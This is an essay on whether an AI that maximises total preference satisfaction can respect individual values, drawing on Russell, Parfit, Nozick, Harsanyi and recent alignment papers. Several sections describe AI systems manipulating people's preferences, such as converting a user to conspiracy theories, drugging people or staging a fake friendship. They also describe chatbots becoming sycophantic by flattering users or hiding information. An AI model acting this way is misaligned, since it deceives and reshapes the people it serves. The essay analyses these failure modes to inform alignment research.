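# Can an AI that maximises total satisfaction respect individual values?

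## The question and a worked example

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act in line with what people want. In one family of proposals, the system learns what each person wants, scores how well each possible action would satisfy each person, and picks the action with the highest total. Adding up satisfaction in this way comes from utilitarianism, the moral theory that ranks actions by the total good they do for everyone affected. Critics of utilitarianism have long worried that the total can rise while some of the people counted in it do badly, and that those people may lose what they care about most.

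Both sides of the question appear in a short exchange in the magazine *Noema*. In April 2024 its editor-in-chief, Nathan Gardels, argued in *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment* that no single conception of the good life suits all times, places and peoples. In his account, Silicon Valley starts from the sovereign individual and China from the person embedded in a collective, and even France and the United States differ. He concluded that aligning AI with "universal values" must mean recognising plural belief systems and "incommensurate" sensibilities, which have no common measure.

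In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels printed a reply from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who heads the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Russell knew of nobody in alignment who wanted to put one universal set of values into a machine. He did not dispute that values are plural, but thought this "far from impossible to handle". A simple utilitarian AI that maximises the sum of utilities for all of humanity, he wrote, "necessarily implements exactly the plurality of values you describe". The system would follow the communitarian outlook that people in China supposedly share when a decision affects only them, and Americans' supposed individualism when it affects only Americans. If an action affects both groups and their preferences conflict, there will have to be tradeoffs, whether an AI, the UN or God makes the choice.

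He also set an upper bound on the weight that deeply held religious beliefs can have, because if someone's belief requires killing you, your right to life trumps it "every time".

### Russell's machine and its terms

The design behind the reply comes from Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) and rests on three principles. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. The uncertainty is there for safety. A machine that may be wrong about what people want has a reason to let them switch it off, because their trying to do so is evidence that it is about to do something they don't want.

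"Preferences" here covers everything that would make you choose one possible future life over another after watching a full film of each, including how other people fare. The machine predicts these preferences without adopting them as its own. In Russell's example, a robot in a vegetarian household learns not to cook meat there, but will cook it for meat-eating neighbours who borrow it for the weekend. In principle, the machine could hold eight billion models of preferences, one for each person.

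That is a complete account of what to do for one person. For many people it needs something more, and Russell's book proposes, as a "plausible answer", giving everyone's preferences equal weight and maximising the sum of their utilities. Three years later, *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) still listed how a machine should decide when its actions affect several people among the open research problems. So in *Noema* Russell was describing what a simple utilitarian AI would do, not presenting a finished design.

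A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes to represent one person's preferences, including preferences between gambles. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions has such a function, and chooses as if to maximise its average value, weighted by probability. One condition is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Preferences between gambles determine the relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers. If Ana scores music at 10, a walk at 6 and silence at 2, she is indifferent between a certain walk and a coin toss between music and silence.

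The zero and the unit are still arbitrary. If all of Ana's numbers were doubled, they would still describe the same preferences. This causes no problem until someone adds her numbers to Ben's. Gardels's word "incommensurate" points to this difficulty, which the example below sets aside by assuming that everyone's numbers are on one scale.

A *maximand* is the single quantity a system tries to make as large as possible. An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one choice or ranking. Adding is one such rule, and voting is another. The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.

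With these in hand, Russell's claim turns out to be a small piece of arithmetic. Write $u_i(a)$ for person $i$'s utility if the system takes action $a$. The system picks the $a$ that makes

$$u_1(a) + u_2(a) + \dots + u_n(a)$$

as large as possible. If a decision makes no difference to Americans, their terms are the same for every option and drop out of the comparison, which leaves only Chinese preferences to settle it. This is correct, but the condition is stricter than it looks. Chinese people disagree with one another too, so the conflict comes back inside the group. And because preferences can be about anything, an American who minds how people live in China has a term that does not drop out.

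### Three people, three rooms

Ana wants music, Ben wants silence and Chloe wants to talk. Each person's preference score is 10 if they get their own choice and 2 if they get someone else's. An AI arranging their evening can give them separate rooms or put all three in one room. It also has a drug that would give each of them a pleasure of 12 but fulfil nobody's preference. We assume that under either room arrangement, each person's pleasure happens to equal their preference score.

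| Arrangement | Ana's preference score | Ben's preference score | Chloe's preference score | Preference total | Pleasure total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rooms | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| One room, music | 10 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| One room, silence | 2 | 10 | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| One room, talk | 2 | 2 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| The drug | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 36 |

An AI that maximises total preference satisfaction chooses separate rooms. The three people don't have to agree on what makes a good evening or give anything up. This is Russell's case of an action that affects only one group, where each group is a single person. It shows that maximising one total doesn't have to impose one way of life, because the total can be highest when three people are doing different things.

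This is a weaker argument for *adding* than it seems, however, because the choice of rule hardly matters when outcomes can be split like this. Moving from any shared room to separate rooms is a Pareto improvement. From the music room, for instance, Ana stays at 10 while Ben and Chloe go from 2 to 10. Any aggregation rule that accepts Pareto improvements will rank separate rooms above each of the shared ones, whether it adds scores, multiplies them or counts only the worst-off person's.

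It starts to matter when there is only one room. The three shared evenings tie at 14, and no move from one to another is a Pareto improvement, because somebody always drops from 10 to 2. Adding the scores gives no reason to choose one evening over another, or to take turns. If Ana cares a little more and scores music at 13, music wins by 17 to 14 every evening, and Ben and Chloe always stay on 2.

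Scarcity has much the same effect. With only two rooms, one person sits alone and the other two share, which gives a total of 22 but leaves somebody with 2. This can happen even when everyone has the same preferences. Russell points out that if everyone wanted to be all-powerful ruler of the universe, most people would be disappointed. Some things are also limited to one, however rich everyone gets. Russell's example is the colour of the sky. If many people want to change it, he suggests making it orange on the third Friday of each month as a possible compromise.

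Separate rooms don't resolve conflicts over preferences about other people. In the three-room example, with music at 10 again, Ana might hate the thought of Ben sitting in silence and lose 9 points whenever he does. Separate rooms would then total 1 + 10 + 10 = 21. Playing music in Ben's room as well would raise the total to 10 + 2 + 10 = 22, so the AI would do that. The result would be the same if Ana didn't mind Ben's silence but nine strangers each lost one point because of it.

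The drug raises a different and prior question, which is what to maximise. It beats separate rooms by 36 to 30 on the pleasure count but scores nothing on the preference count, because *preference satisfaction* means that the world is as the person wants it, whatever the person feels. (If Ana wanted the drug, it would score for her like anything else.) Both columns use the same people and the same aggregation rule, and differ only in what is maximised. The philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine is the famous version of the case. Russell repeats a warning from the researcher Stuart Armstrong that machines told to maximise pleasure might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips".

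Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) traces Russell's thesis to 2014, when he was listening to choral music on the Paris metro and it struck him that the purpose of AI was in some sense the aggregate quality of human experience. By 2019 his principle was about preferences instead, and his answer to Gardels depends on that. An AI that maximised pleasure would eliminate the plurality among Ana, Ben and Chloe by giving them all the same drug.

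### What it would mean to respect Ben

Suppose there is one room, Ana scores music at 13, and the AI plays music every evening. Has it respected Ben's values?

In one sense the AI has respected his values. His preference for silence lost, but it went into the total at the same weight as everyone else's, and nobody replaced it with a view about what he ought to like. His distaste for music took 8 points off that option. This is respect as *inclusion*. Russell claims it for the simple utilitarian AI in *Noema*, and an equally weighted sum of accurate preferences provides it by construction.

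In another sense the AI has not respected Ben at all, since the other two's satisfaction could have outweighed anything he cares about. On this reading, respect means that each person has some *protection* that the total cannot override. Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes rights as claims by individuals against collectives that "resist aggregation". He cites the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's description of rights as "trumps" over general utility and Nozick's description of them as "side-constraints" on what anyone may do in pursuit of it. For example, Ben could have a small protection of this kind if he were guaranteed a quiet hour each evening, however high music scores. Gabriel also suspects that such protections will be harder to guarantee in systems that learn by maximising a reward, a structure they share with utilitarianism.

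Russell's remarks fall somewhere between the two. In the book he responds to the objection that a utilitarian would cut up one person for organs to save five. He says a utilitarian wouldn't consider such a policy because it would make life intolerably insecure for everyone. That may well be true of a known policy, but it still makes the person's right depend on total satisfaction. The person is safe because killing them would reduce the total, and they would be less safe if nobody ever found out.

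The remark about religious belief goes further, perhaps further than a sum allows. "Every time" implies guaranteed protection, which a limit on the weight of each believer's wish can't provide. If a life counts for 1,000 and each believer's wish to end it counts for at most 1, then 1,001 believers can outweigh it. Limiting the believers' combined weight to below 1,000 would protect the life, but the system would then no longer be adding up people's utilities with equal weight.

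Protecting individuals also has a drawback, because it can lower the total. Suppose the AI can divide the evening between music, silence and talk, with each activity's scores counted in proportion to its time, and nobody may fall below 4. The highest total then comes from spending half the evening on music and a quarter each on silence and talk. Ana gets 7.5 and Ben and Chloe get 4 each, for a total of 15.5, compared with 17 for music all evening. The minimum therefore lowers the total by 1.5. Ana loses more than 1.5, while Ben and Chloe together gain.

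The one-room problem already arises with chatbots. In the usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers ask people which of two answers is better and fit a single score to all their choices. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that when people really disagree, this fitting acts as a rule for aggregating their preferences as well as estimating a score statistically, whether or not anyone chose it for that purpose.

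Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, worked out how such rules affect individuals. They took the choices that 2,387 people had made between chatbot answers, estimated each person's utility function, and calculated how each would fare under one shared model. When the shared model maximised total welfare, some people ended up worse off than under a model that picks between the two answers at random. The same happened under RLHF. Adding a welfare floor for each person kept anyone from falling below it, but higher floors reduced average welfare more. Most of the loss in average welfare came from a small number of people whose floors were hard to meet.

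These calculations use fitted preferences, not a trial of a deployed chatbot, and they assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features of an answer. Within those limits, they reproduce the result of the one-room evening example with real rather than invented disagreements.

The two kinds of respect are also closer mathematically than the philosophy suggests. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that maximising a total subject to floors is equivalent to maximising a different total, which gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below their floor. In the divided evening, Ben and Chloe each get a weight of 1.375 and Ana gets 1. With those weights, music, silence and talk tie, and the floor determines how the evening is divided among them. But nobody could have known the 1.375 beforehand, because it depends on what all three people want and on what the room allows.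 Somebody also has to decide that the floor is 4 rather than 3 or 5. Wojtowicz and colleagues treat the choice of who decides as a question of governance and leave it open.

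## Pleasure, felt satisfaction and fulfilled preferences

Anyone who sets a floor of 4 or compares totals of 14 and 17 must first decide what the numbers measure. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, sorted theories of what is good for a person into three kinds. On hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the one that makes them happiest. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is the one that best fulfils their desires over their whole life. On objective list theories, some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Somebody would have to write the list for an AI that used an objective list theory. The proposals here take their values from the people affected, so pleasure and preferences are the main candidates for what the AI would maximise.

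*Felt satisfaction*, a third candidate, is easy to confuse with the other two. It is the experience of being content with how things are going, so it depends on what a person believes they have. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes a similar theory of well-being, on which people are better off if they *believe* they are getting what they want.

### The false friend

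Suppose Ben wants a true friend, someone who likes him for himself. An AI could introduce him to someone who comes to like him but is sometimes busy or blunt. It could hire an actor to pose as his friend, who is always charming and never reveals the pretence. Or it could give him a drug that produces intense pleasure but leaves him aware that he has no friends.

| What the AI supplies | Pleasure | Felt satisfaction | Preference for a true friend |
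|---|---|---|---|
| A true friend | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| An actor, never found out | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| The drug | 12 | 2 | 0 |

A system that maximises pleasure gives Ben the drug, a system that maximises felt satisfaction hires the actor, and only a system that maximises fulfilled preferences finds him a friend.

At the extreme, the pleasure maximiser would give everybody the same drug. The felt-satisfaction maximiser would have to tailor its illusions to what each person wants. Ben needs a convincing friend, while a novelist needs convincing reviews. The resulting world might look as varied as the one Russell described to Gardels, but much of what people believed about their own lives would be false. If lowering people's expectations were easier than fooling them, the system would do that instead. Drugs and illusions don't help the preference maximiser unless somebody wants them. It has to change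 the world to fit people's preferences, or change the preferences to ones that are already satisfied.

Ben's actor closely resembles a case that the philosopher Shelly Kagan published in 1994. A businessman is happy because his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. In a second version of his life, everything feels the same to him, but all these people are deceiving him for their own gain. Both lives contain the same amount of pleasure, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the first seems better.

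### The experience machine

Nozick's experience machine can do what both the drug and the actor do. In his 1989 version, it can give you any experiences you like for the rest of your life, such as writing a great poem, bringing about world peace or being loved by someone you love. You will forget that you plugged in, so you will believe it is all real. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside.

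Bramble (2016) sets out the argument in *The Experience Machine*: plugging in would not be best for you, but it would be if hedonism were true, so hedonism is false. Most people refuse to plug in. In 2014, 84% of the people the philosopher Dan Weijers asked refused, as did 71% in a later study that used a shorter version of the story.

Hedonists have several replies, some of them good. People may simply be attached to the life they already have. When Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine that they were already in a machine and could leave, the share choosing reality fell to 13% in one version. His sample was small, but Weijers saw a similar shift when he asked about a stranger who had already spent half her life in a machine, and 55% chose pleasure over reality for her. Hedonists can also point out that about a third of the people who turned down Weijers's machine seemed to reject something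 the story stipulates, for instance by worrying that the machine might malfunction.

Bramble thinks such replies miss the point, because Nozick asks what you would choose only to prompt a judgement about what would be best for you, and you can make that judgement directly, assuming the machine never malfunctions. Some hedonists have therefore tried to explain the judgement away. Matthew Silverstein, in *In Defense of Happiness*, argues roughly that people learn to want contact with reality because wanting it tends to make them happy, and that their intuitions about well-being then reflect this desire. Roger Crisp suggests that evolution favoured people who valued honesty and real accomplishment, because they were harder to fool and their groups rewarded them. Bramble asks how a person's own desire would become a judgement about what is good for other people, and which intuitions about well-being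 could not be explained away in the same way. The second question is probably harder for hedonists, since the intuition that pleasure is good presumably has an evolutionary history too.

Another hedonist, Fred Feldman, gives less weight to pleasures that people take in things that aren't true. If Ben's pleasure in the actor's company counted at half its value, it would score 4.5, less than the true friend's 7. But Ben isn't mistaken about anything when he takes the drug, so the drug would keep its score of 12, the highest of the three. Feldman's version addresses deception, but an AI that followed it could still drug people.

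The positive case for hedonism rests on what Bramble's *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* calls the experience requirement, which holds that something can benefit or harm a being only if it affects that being's experience. If Ben never finds out about the actor and nothing ever feels different to him, it is fair to ask how he has been harmed. Intuitions are less firm here than about the machine. In one survey, more than 90% of people preferred a real life to an equally pleasant machine life for a stranger, but they had no option to say that the two were equally good. Bramble finds it much more intuitive that two lives with identical experiences are equally good than that it would be best for someone to plug into the machine halfway through her life.

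So the machine is no longer the decisive argument that many philosophers took it for. But the dispute is about what is good for Ben, and an AI could get that right and still ignore his values. If Ben refuses to plug in, perhaps only because he is attached to the life he has, that is still his decision. A pleasure maximiser would plug him in anyway, whereas a preference maximiser would plug in only the minority who want it. Nozick would have objected to that too, because he thought contact with reality matters whether or not people want it. Bramble therefore suggests treating the machine as an objection to both hedonism and desire theories. But if the aim is to follow people's own values, it seems right to give the machine to those who want it.

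### What people would want if they knew more

Harsanyi, who made the best-known argument for adding up utilities, did not want those utilities to measure happiness. *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, his working paper for the United Nations University's development economics institute, gives several reasons. People want outcomes in the outside world, such as love, respect and worthwhile accomplishments, and they want them to be real even if an illusion would feel exactly the same. Pleasure often depends on desire, as when fans enjoy their team's victory because they already wanted the team to win. He also argues that happiness theory makes real altruism impossible, since parents who make sacrifices for their children would be doing so mainly for their own happiness.

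The argument about altruism is weaker than the others. It works against the claim that people only pursue their own happiness. But a hedonist about well-being can accept that parents act for their children's sake and still hold that only pleasure makes anyone's life better.

Harsanyi would add up people's *informed preferences*, the ones they would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it, rather than their *actual preferences*. In his example, Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B, which would do nothing for him, because he doesn't know that medicine A is the best treatment. His actual preference is for B, but his informed preference is for A. Harsanyi would also leave out what he calls spurious preferences, such as a compulsive hand-washer's "preference" for washing again. He goes by a drug addict's own judgement after careful thought, so an addict who decides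 to quit and seeks medical help really does prefer quitting, even if he keeps giving in.

Informed preferences also help with the case of Ben's actor. Harsanyi defines "informed satisfaction" as, roughly, how satisfied a person would be if he knew the relevant facts and his preferences had adjusted to them. Ben's satisfaction with the actor is high only because he doesn't know the facts, so his informed satisfaction would be low.

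The drawback of using informed preferences is that somebody has to decide what Ben or Ron would want if he were informed. Harsanyi admits in a note that nobody has direct access to "correct information". If I define your informed preferences, I have to use the best information I have, whereas if you define them, you use the beliefs that produced your actual preferences, and the two coincide. So whenever an AI finds a gap between what you say you want and what you would want if informed, it disagrees with you about the facts. It may well be right, as a doctor would be about Ron, but this allows it to overrule what you now say you want in the name of your own preferences.

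The risk grows when there is no simple fact involved, such as which medicine is right. Harsanyi suggests that if most knowledgeable people value something highly and one person shows no interest in it, we can reasonably assume that he would value it too if he were better informed, unless some special disability keeps him from enjoying it. By that reasoning, we would assume that a hermit who doesn't want friends is either badly informed or unable to enjoy friendship. An AI that inferred people's informed preferences this way would tend to pull unusual people towards the majority's preferences, and they have the most to lose from such a mistake.

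Harsanyi did not want anyone to force informed preferences on people. He thought a democratic society may use force to prevent self-damaging behaviour only if the damage would be utterly intolerable or would seriously hurt innocent bystanders, though anyone may refuse to help with the behaviour. For example, someone may refuse to buy an alcoholic another drink but may not forcibly stop him from drinking. This restraint is a separate moral rule, and it isn't part of a system that simply maximises the total satisfaction of informed preferences. Refusing to help is also a much more serious act for an AI that people rely on for most of what they do than for one drinking companion.

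Taking people's choices at face value is also risky. Li (2026) notes in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that current alignment methods mostly work from revealed preferences, which people show through their choices. People may choose on the basis of misinformation, or may have learned to want only what their circumstances allow. In the two decision-making experiments Li cites, about half the participants made choices that standard models of rational preference don't allow, and no single standard utility function describes such choices.

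### People who are cheap to satisfy

The total of fulfilled preferences rises just as much when people come to want what they already have, or what is easy to supply, as when the world changes to match what they want. In the one-room evening example, an AI that made Ben and Chloe like music as much as Ana does would reach a total of 30 without needing more rooms.

*unwanted desires 12* (2016), an open letter to the philosopher Chris Heathwood, quotes Parfit's classic example. Parfit tells you, "I am about to make your life go better". He will inject you with an addictive drug, and you will then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The drug gives no pleasure, but you will always have plenty of it. If each fulfilled craving counts for 5, the addiction adds 50,000 to your total over 10,000 mornings. You may also have a desire not to be an addict, but it would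 have to count for more than 50,000 to outweigh the cravings. Almost nobody would accept that the addiction makes your life better.

Parfit's own response is to count *global* preferences, which are about one's whole life or a large part of it, instead of adding up individual desires. You would presumably prefer your life without the addiction to your life with it. This works as long as nobody can alter the global preference. If the injection also made you glad to be an addict, your global preference would favour the drug too. The philosopher Christoph Fehige proposes counting only frustrated preferences. Creating a craving and then fulfilling it would add nothing, but a system could still score well by removing any desire that is hard to fulfil.

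*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* considers a pill that would make a happy person abandon their career, goals and loved ones, but would raise their lifetime well-being, including the satisfaction of their desires. It argues that taking the pill could be worse for the person if they would rather keep their existing attachments. An AI that maximises lifetime preference satisfaction would hand out the pill. This would pass the test of inclusion, because every preference would get its full weight for as long as it lasted, but the person might keep none of their original values.

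There is already evidence that software can influence people on a large scale. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changes to the news feed shifted the emotions people expressed. In another study, people who stopped using Facebook before the 2018 US election became less politically polarised and reported higher well-being. These changes in mood, opinion and habit don't show that a system has replaced anyone's deeper values, but they make it unsafe to assume that people's preferences will stay the same while an AI works to satisfy them.

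### Which version of a person to score

If preferences can change, a system has to choose which time's preferences to use. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) opens with Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it for fast food. Counting only a person's present preferences, which Harsanyi thought avoided this sort of problem, doesn't help an AI that acts over months or years. Alice's present preferences can change during that time, and what the AI does now affects what she will want later.

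Carroll and colleagues, who include Russell, put the problem into mathematics. The standard model of a machine acting over time is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states of the world, a set of actions, probabilities for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function that scores each step. They add a variable $\theta$ for the person's cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person judges things. The AI's actions can change $\theta$ as well as the world, and each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. Over $H$ steps, the system maximises

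$$R_\theta(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_\theta(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_\theta(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H).$$

Each term scores one step based on the state of the world before the step, the AI's action and the resulting state. The difficulty is choosing $\theta$.

In one of their examples, an AI can either leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob currently rates each step on which he sees the theories at −100, but once he believed them he would rate it at 100. Suppose the AI shows him the theories three times.

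| Whose preferences score each step | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |

Scoring each step by Bob's preferences at the time makes converting him worthwhile from the third step on. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over the long run do something similar. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and cannot return from the second to the first. If the best long-run average score is higher after the change than without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change. Planning only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem, because some influence raises the score immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets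 the click now but loses the reader's trust later.

Scoring by *final* preferences is worse. By this measure, the AI should convert Bob even if there is only one step, because only the preferences he ends up with count. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to RLHF, in which people judge an answer after reading it, so a model can gain by flattering them or hiding information. They suggest that this may help explain why chatbots trained this way are often sycophantic.

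Judging outcomes by Bob's *initial* preferences protects him from being converted, but only because he started out sceptical. If he had been a conspiracy theorist when the AI learned his preferences, it would keep showing him the theories, and if he later drifted away from them on his own, it would pull him back. Using initial preferences can also still give the AI a reason to change people. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that judges outcomes by his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy it made him.

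A third approach is to allow only changes that the person approves of, but this requires deciding which version of the person has to approve. One option is to privilege a single set of preferences. Carroll and colleagues put coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) in this category. CEV is the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. Privileging one set has the same problem as using informed preferences, since somebody has to decide which set is right. Derek's case also shows that even a well-chosen set can lead a system to turn the person into someone else.

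Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is to accept a plan only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the accepted plans, the AI picks one that can't be improved under one set of preferences without becoming worse under another. This amounts to requiring a Pareto improvement among the person's possible selves. The rule stops the AI from making Bob a conspiracy theorist, but it would also stop the AI from talking him out of the theories if he already believed them, because that plan would score worse than doing nothing under the preferences he has as a believer. In Bob's case, the only acceptable plan is to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring in all, and each either rewards influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be of much use. These problems remain even though they assume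 that the AI knows everyone's possible preferences and exactly how they change, which no real system does.

Kanwal and Tran take up the problem from there. They object that doing nothing always passes the test of asking every version, so an AI that used the test would often do nothing. They prefer to let it influence people within limits. Their system estimates a person's well-being and maximises it, subject to several constraints. The person has to endorse how things went, judged by the preferences they have at the end. The AI may not make their factual beliefs less accurate. And it has an influence budget $B$:

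$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) \le B$$

Here $d$ measures distance, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t]$ is the person's expected preference state at time $t$ under the AI's plan, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]$ is the expected state under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. A second limit restricts how far preferences may move in any one step.

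The endorsement rule alone would fail in the same way as final preferences do, because Bob the believer endorses his conversion. The rule about factual beliefs would protect him, at least if the theories are false. It wouldn't protect Ben if an AI trained him to like music, because liking music isn't a factual error, so only the budget could protect him. But as written, the budget compares *average* preference states, so a plan that was equally likely to push someone hard in either of two opposite directions could register as no influence.

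Kanwal and Tran offer a sketch and have not tested it on people or machines. They don't settle how large the budget should be, how to measure distance or which baseline to use. They accept that not intervening is the wrong baseline when someone's existing path includes addiction or violence, because that person may need help to change. So somebody still has to judge which changes count as improvements for Parfit's addict.

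### Finding preferences in the physical world

All of these proposals assume that we already know who has preferences. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, tries to do without that assumption. His world is a cellular automaton, a collection of cells that each hold one of a few values and change step by step under a fixed rule. Nothing in it is labelled a "person". There are only *structures*, meaning any finite set of cells together with the values they hold, and he needs a way to determine what each structure wants, if anything.

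He does this with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence. Imagine that somebody chose the structure in order to achieve a goal, and ask which goal it was most likely to be. For a utility function $u$ and a structure $str$ that exists at time $i$,

$$P(u \mid str@i) = \frac{P(str@i \mid u)\,P(u)}{P(str@i)}.$$

$P(u)$ is the plausibility of the goal before looking at the structure, and $P(str@i \mid u)$ is the chance that a roughly rational chooser with that goal would pick this structure. For example, suppose there are only two hypotheses about a thermostat, that it "wants" the room warm (prior probability 0.1) and that it doesn't care about anything (0.9). If a chooser who wanted warmth would pick this device with probability 0.02 and one who didn't care would pick it with probability 0.0001, the probability that the thermostat wants warmth is about 96%.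 If a great many other objects would warm the room equally well, so that the 0.02 fell to 0.0002, this probability would be only 18%. The method therefore avoids treating everything that happens to have some effect as if it wanted that effect.

A structure's welfare is the average of all possible utility functions, each applied to the entire history $h$ of the world and weighted by its probability. The quantity to maximise is the sum of this welfare over every structure at every time:

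$$\sum_{i}\ \sum_{str@i}\ \sum_{u} P(u \mid str@i)\,u(h)$$

The method does not test whether something is alive, conscious or a person. Oesterheld expects rocks and similar objects to mostly get "don't care" functions, which have the same value whatever happens and so don't affect any decision.

The formula scores every version of Bob. The sceptical Bob of Monday and the believing Bob of every later day each get a term that scores the whole history. But if the AI converts him early, the believers far outnumber the sceptic, so the loophole remains. The sum also runs over every finite set of cells. Taken literally, it counts Ben, Ben minus one cell and Ben plus a bit of his chair as separate structures, so Ben's weight depends on how many such overlapping structures seem to share his goals.

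Oesterheld acknowledges that the formula leaves much to choice. The prior $P(u)$ is ultimately subjective, though he suggests making simpler goals more probable. $P(str@i \mid u)$ depends on what counts as a rational choice, which decision theorists still dispute. He also sets aside the problem of putting different utility functions on one scale. The infinite sums may not converge, and their value can depend on the order of the terms. No computer could evaluate the formula even for a simple cellular automaton, so it is hard to check whether its results would be acceptable. He warns that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the comparison between histories, so that what people want would hardly affect the result.

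## Learning the preferences of many people

Oesterheld's formula has to identify which parts of the world have preferences at all. Systems that people can actually build have an easier task, because their designers already know that Ana, Ben and Chloe have preferences. These systems still have to learn what those preferences are, and the only evidence is what people do, choose or write down.

### Reading preferences from behaviour

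In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and the machine searches for behaviour that earns a high score. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the machine observes behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. If Ben leaves the room whenever music starts, a function that scores silence above music explains his behaviour better than one that scores them equally.

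People make mistakes, so many versions assume that behaviour is noisily rational, with the chance of each action proportional to the exponential of its value. If silence is worth 2 to Ben and music 1, he would choose silence about 73% of the time. The machine looks for the values that make his choices most likely. This allows for occasional slips, but people also make systematic mistakes. If Ben always puts off leaving until he has a headache, a machine that treats mistakes as random will overestimate how much he likes music.

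*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the problem extends beyond a few known biases. It describes a person as a reward function $R$, which represents what they want, and a *planner* $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all their biases. The machine observes only the behaviour $\pi$, and every pair with $p(R) = \pi$ fits it. For any reward function, some planner produces the observed behaviour. Ben may prefer silence and act sensibly, love music and reliably do the opposite of what he wants, or want nothing and leave by reflex. More observation doesn't help, because all three accounts can predict the same behaviour in every situation.

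Choosing the simplest account of Ben's behaviour doesn't let us infer what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. The reflex account is among the simplest, since it needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A realistic account is longer because it has to describe Ben's wants and his biases separately. The account on which he wants the exact opposite is only slightly longer than the realistic one, because it just reverses the signs of the planner and the reward function. This argument depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, and nobody has precisely defined what counts as reasonable, but it is hard to see why a language that is natural for the task would favour the right answer.

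People still manage to work out one another's preferences. They assume others are mostly sensible, with familiar weaknesses, and they often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann call such starting points normative assumptions, and a machine can't get them from observation alone. This qualifies Russell's principle that behaviour is the ultimate source of information about preferences. Somebody has to tell the machine, directly or through its design, which of Ben's actions to count as mistakes. Identifying what Harsanyi called informed preferences takes the same kind of judgement.

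### When several people teach one machine

A machine can learn a person's preferences by acting with them as well as by watching them. In an *assistance game*, which is a formal version of Russell's design, a person and a machine act together and receive the same payoff, but only the person knows what it is. This gives the machine a reason to learn and the person a reason to teach, so the person may do things that would be pointless if they were alone. For example, Ben might switch the music off, on and off again to show the machine what is bothering him.

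*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, including Russell, 2020) extends the assistance game to several people. The machine tries to maximise their total payoff, while each person cares about their own. Because the people and the machine no longer share a goal, people may mislead the machine when teaching it their preferences.

Suppose Ana likes the volume at 6 and Ben likes it at 2, on a scale from 0 to 10. Each sets a dial once, and the machine uses the average. If both are honest, the volume is 4. But if Ben turns his dial to 0, the volume drops to 3, which suits him better. Ana can respond by turning hers to 10, which raises the volume to 5. Neither can now gain by changing their own setting. If each person's loss grows with the square of the distance from their favourite volume, total satisfaction would have been higher at 4, and the machine has wrongly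 learned that Ana prefers 10 and Ben prefers 0.

Fickinger and colleagues found the same incentive in a simulation where two people demonstrated routes through a small grid and a machine learned one reward function from both. The second person did best by behaving naturally when the two wanted similar things, but when the first person wanted something quite different, the second did better by taking a route they would never have taken alone.

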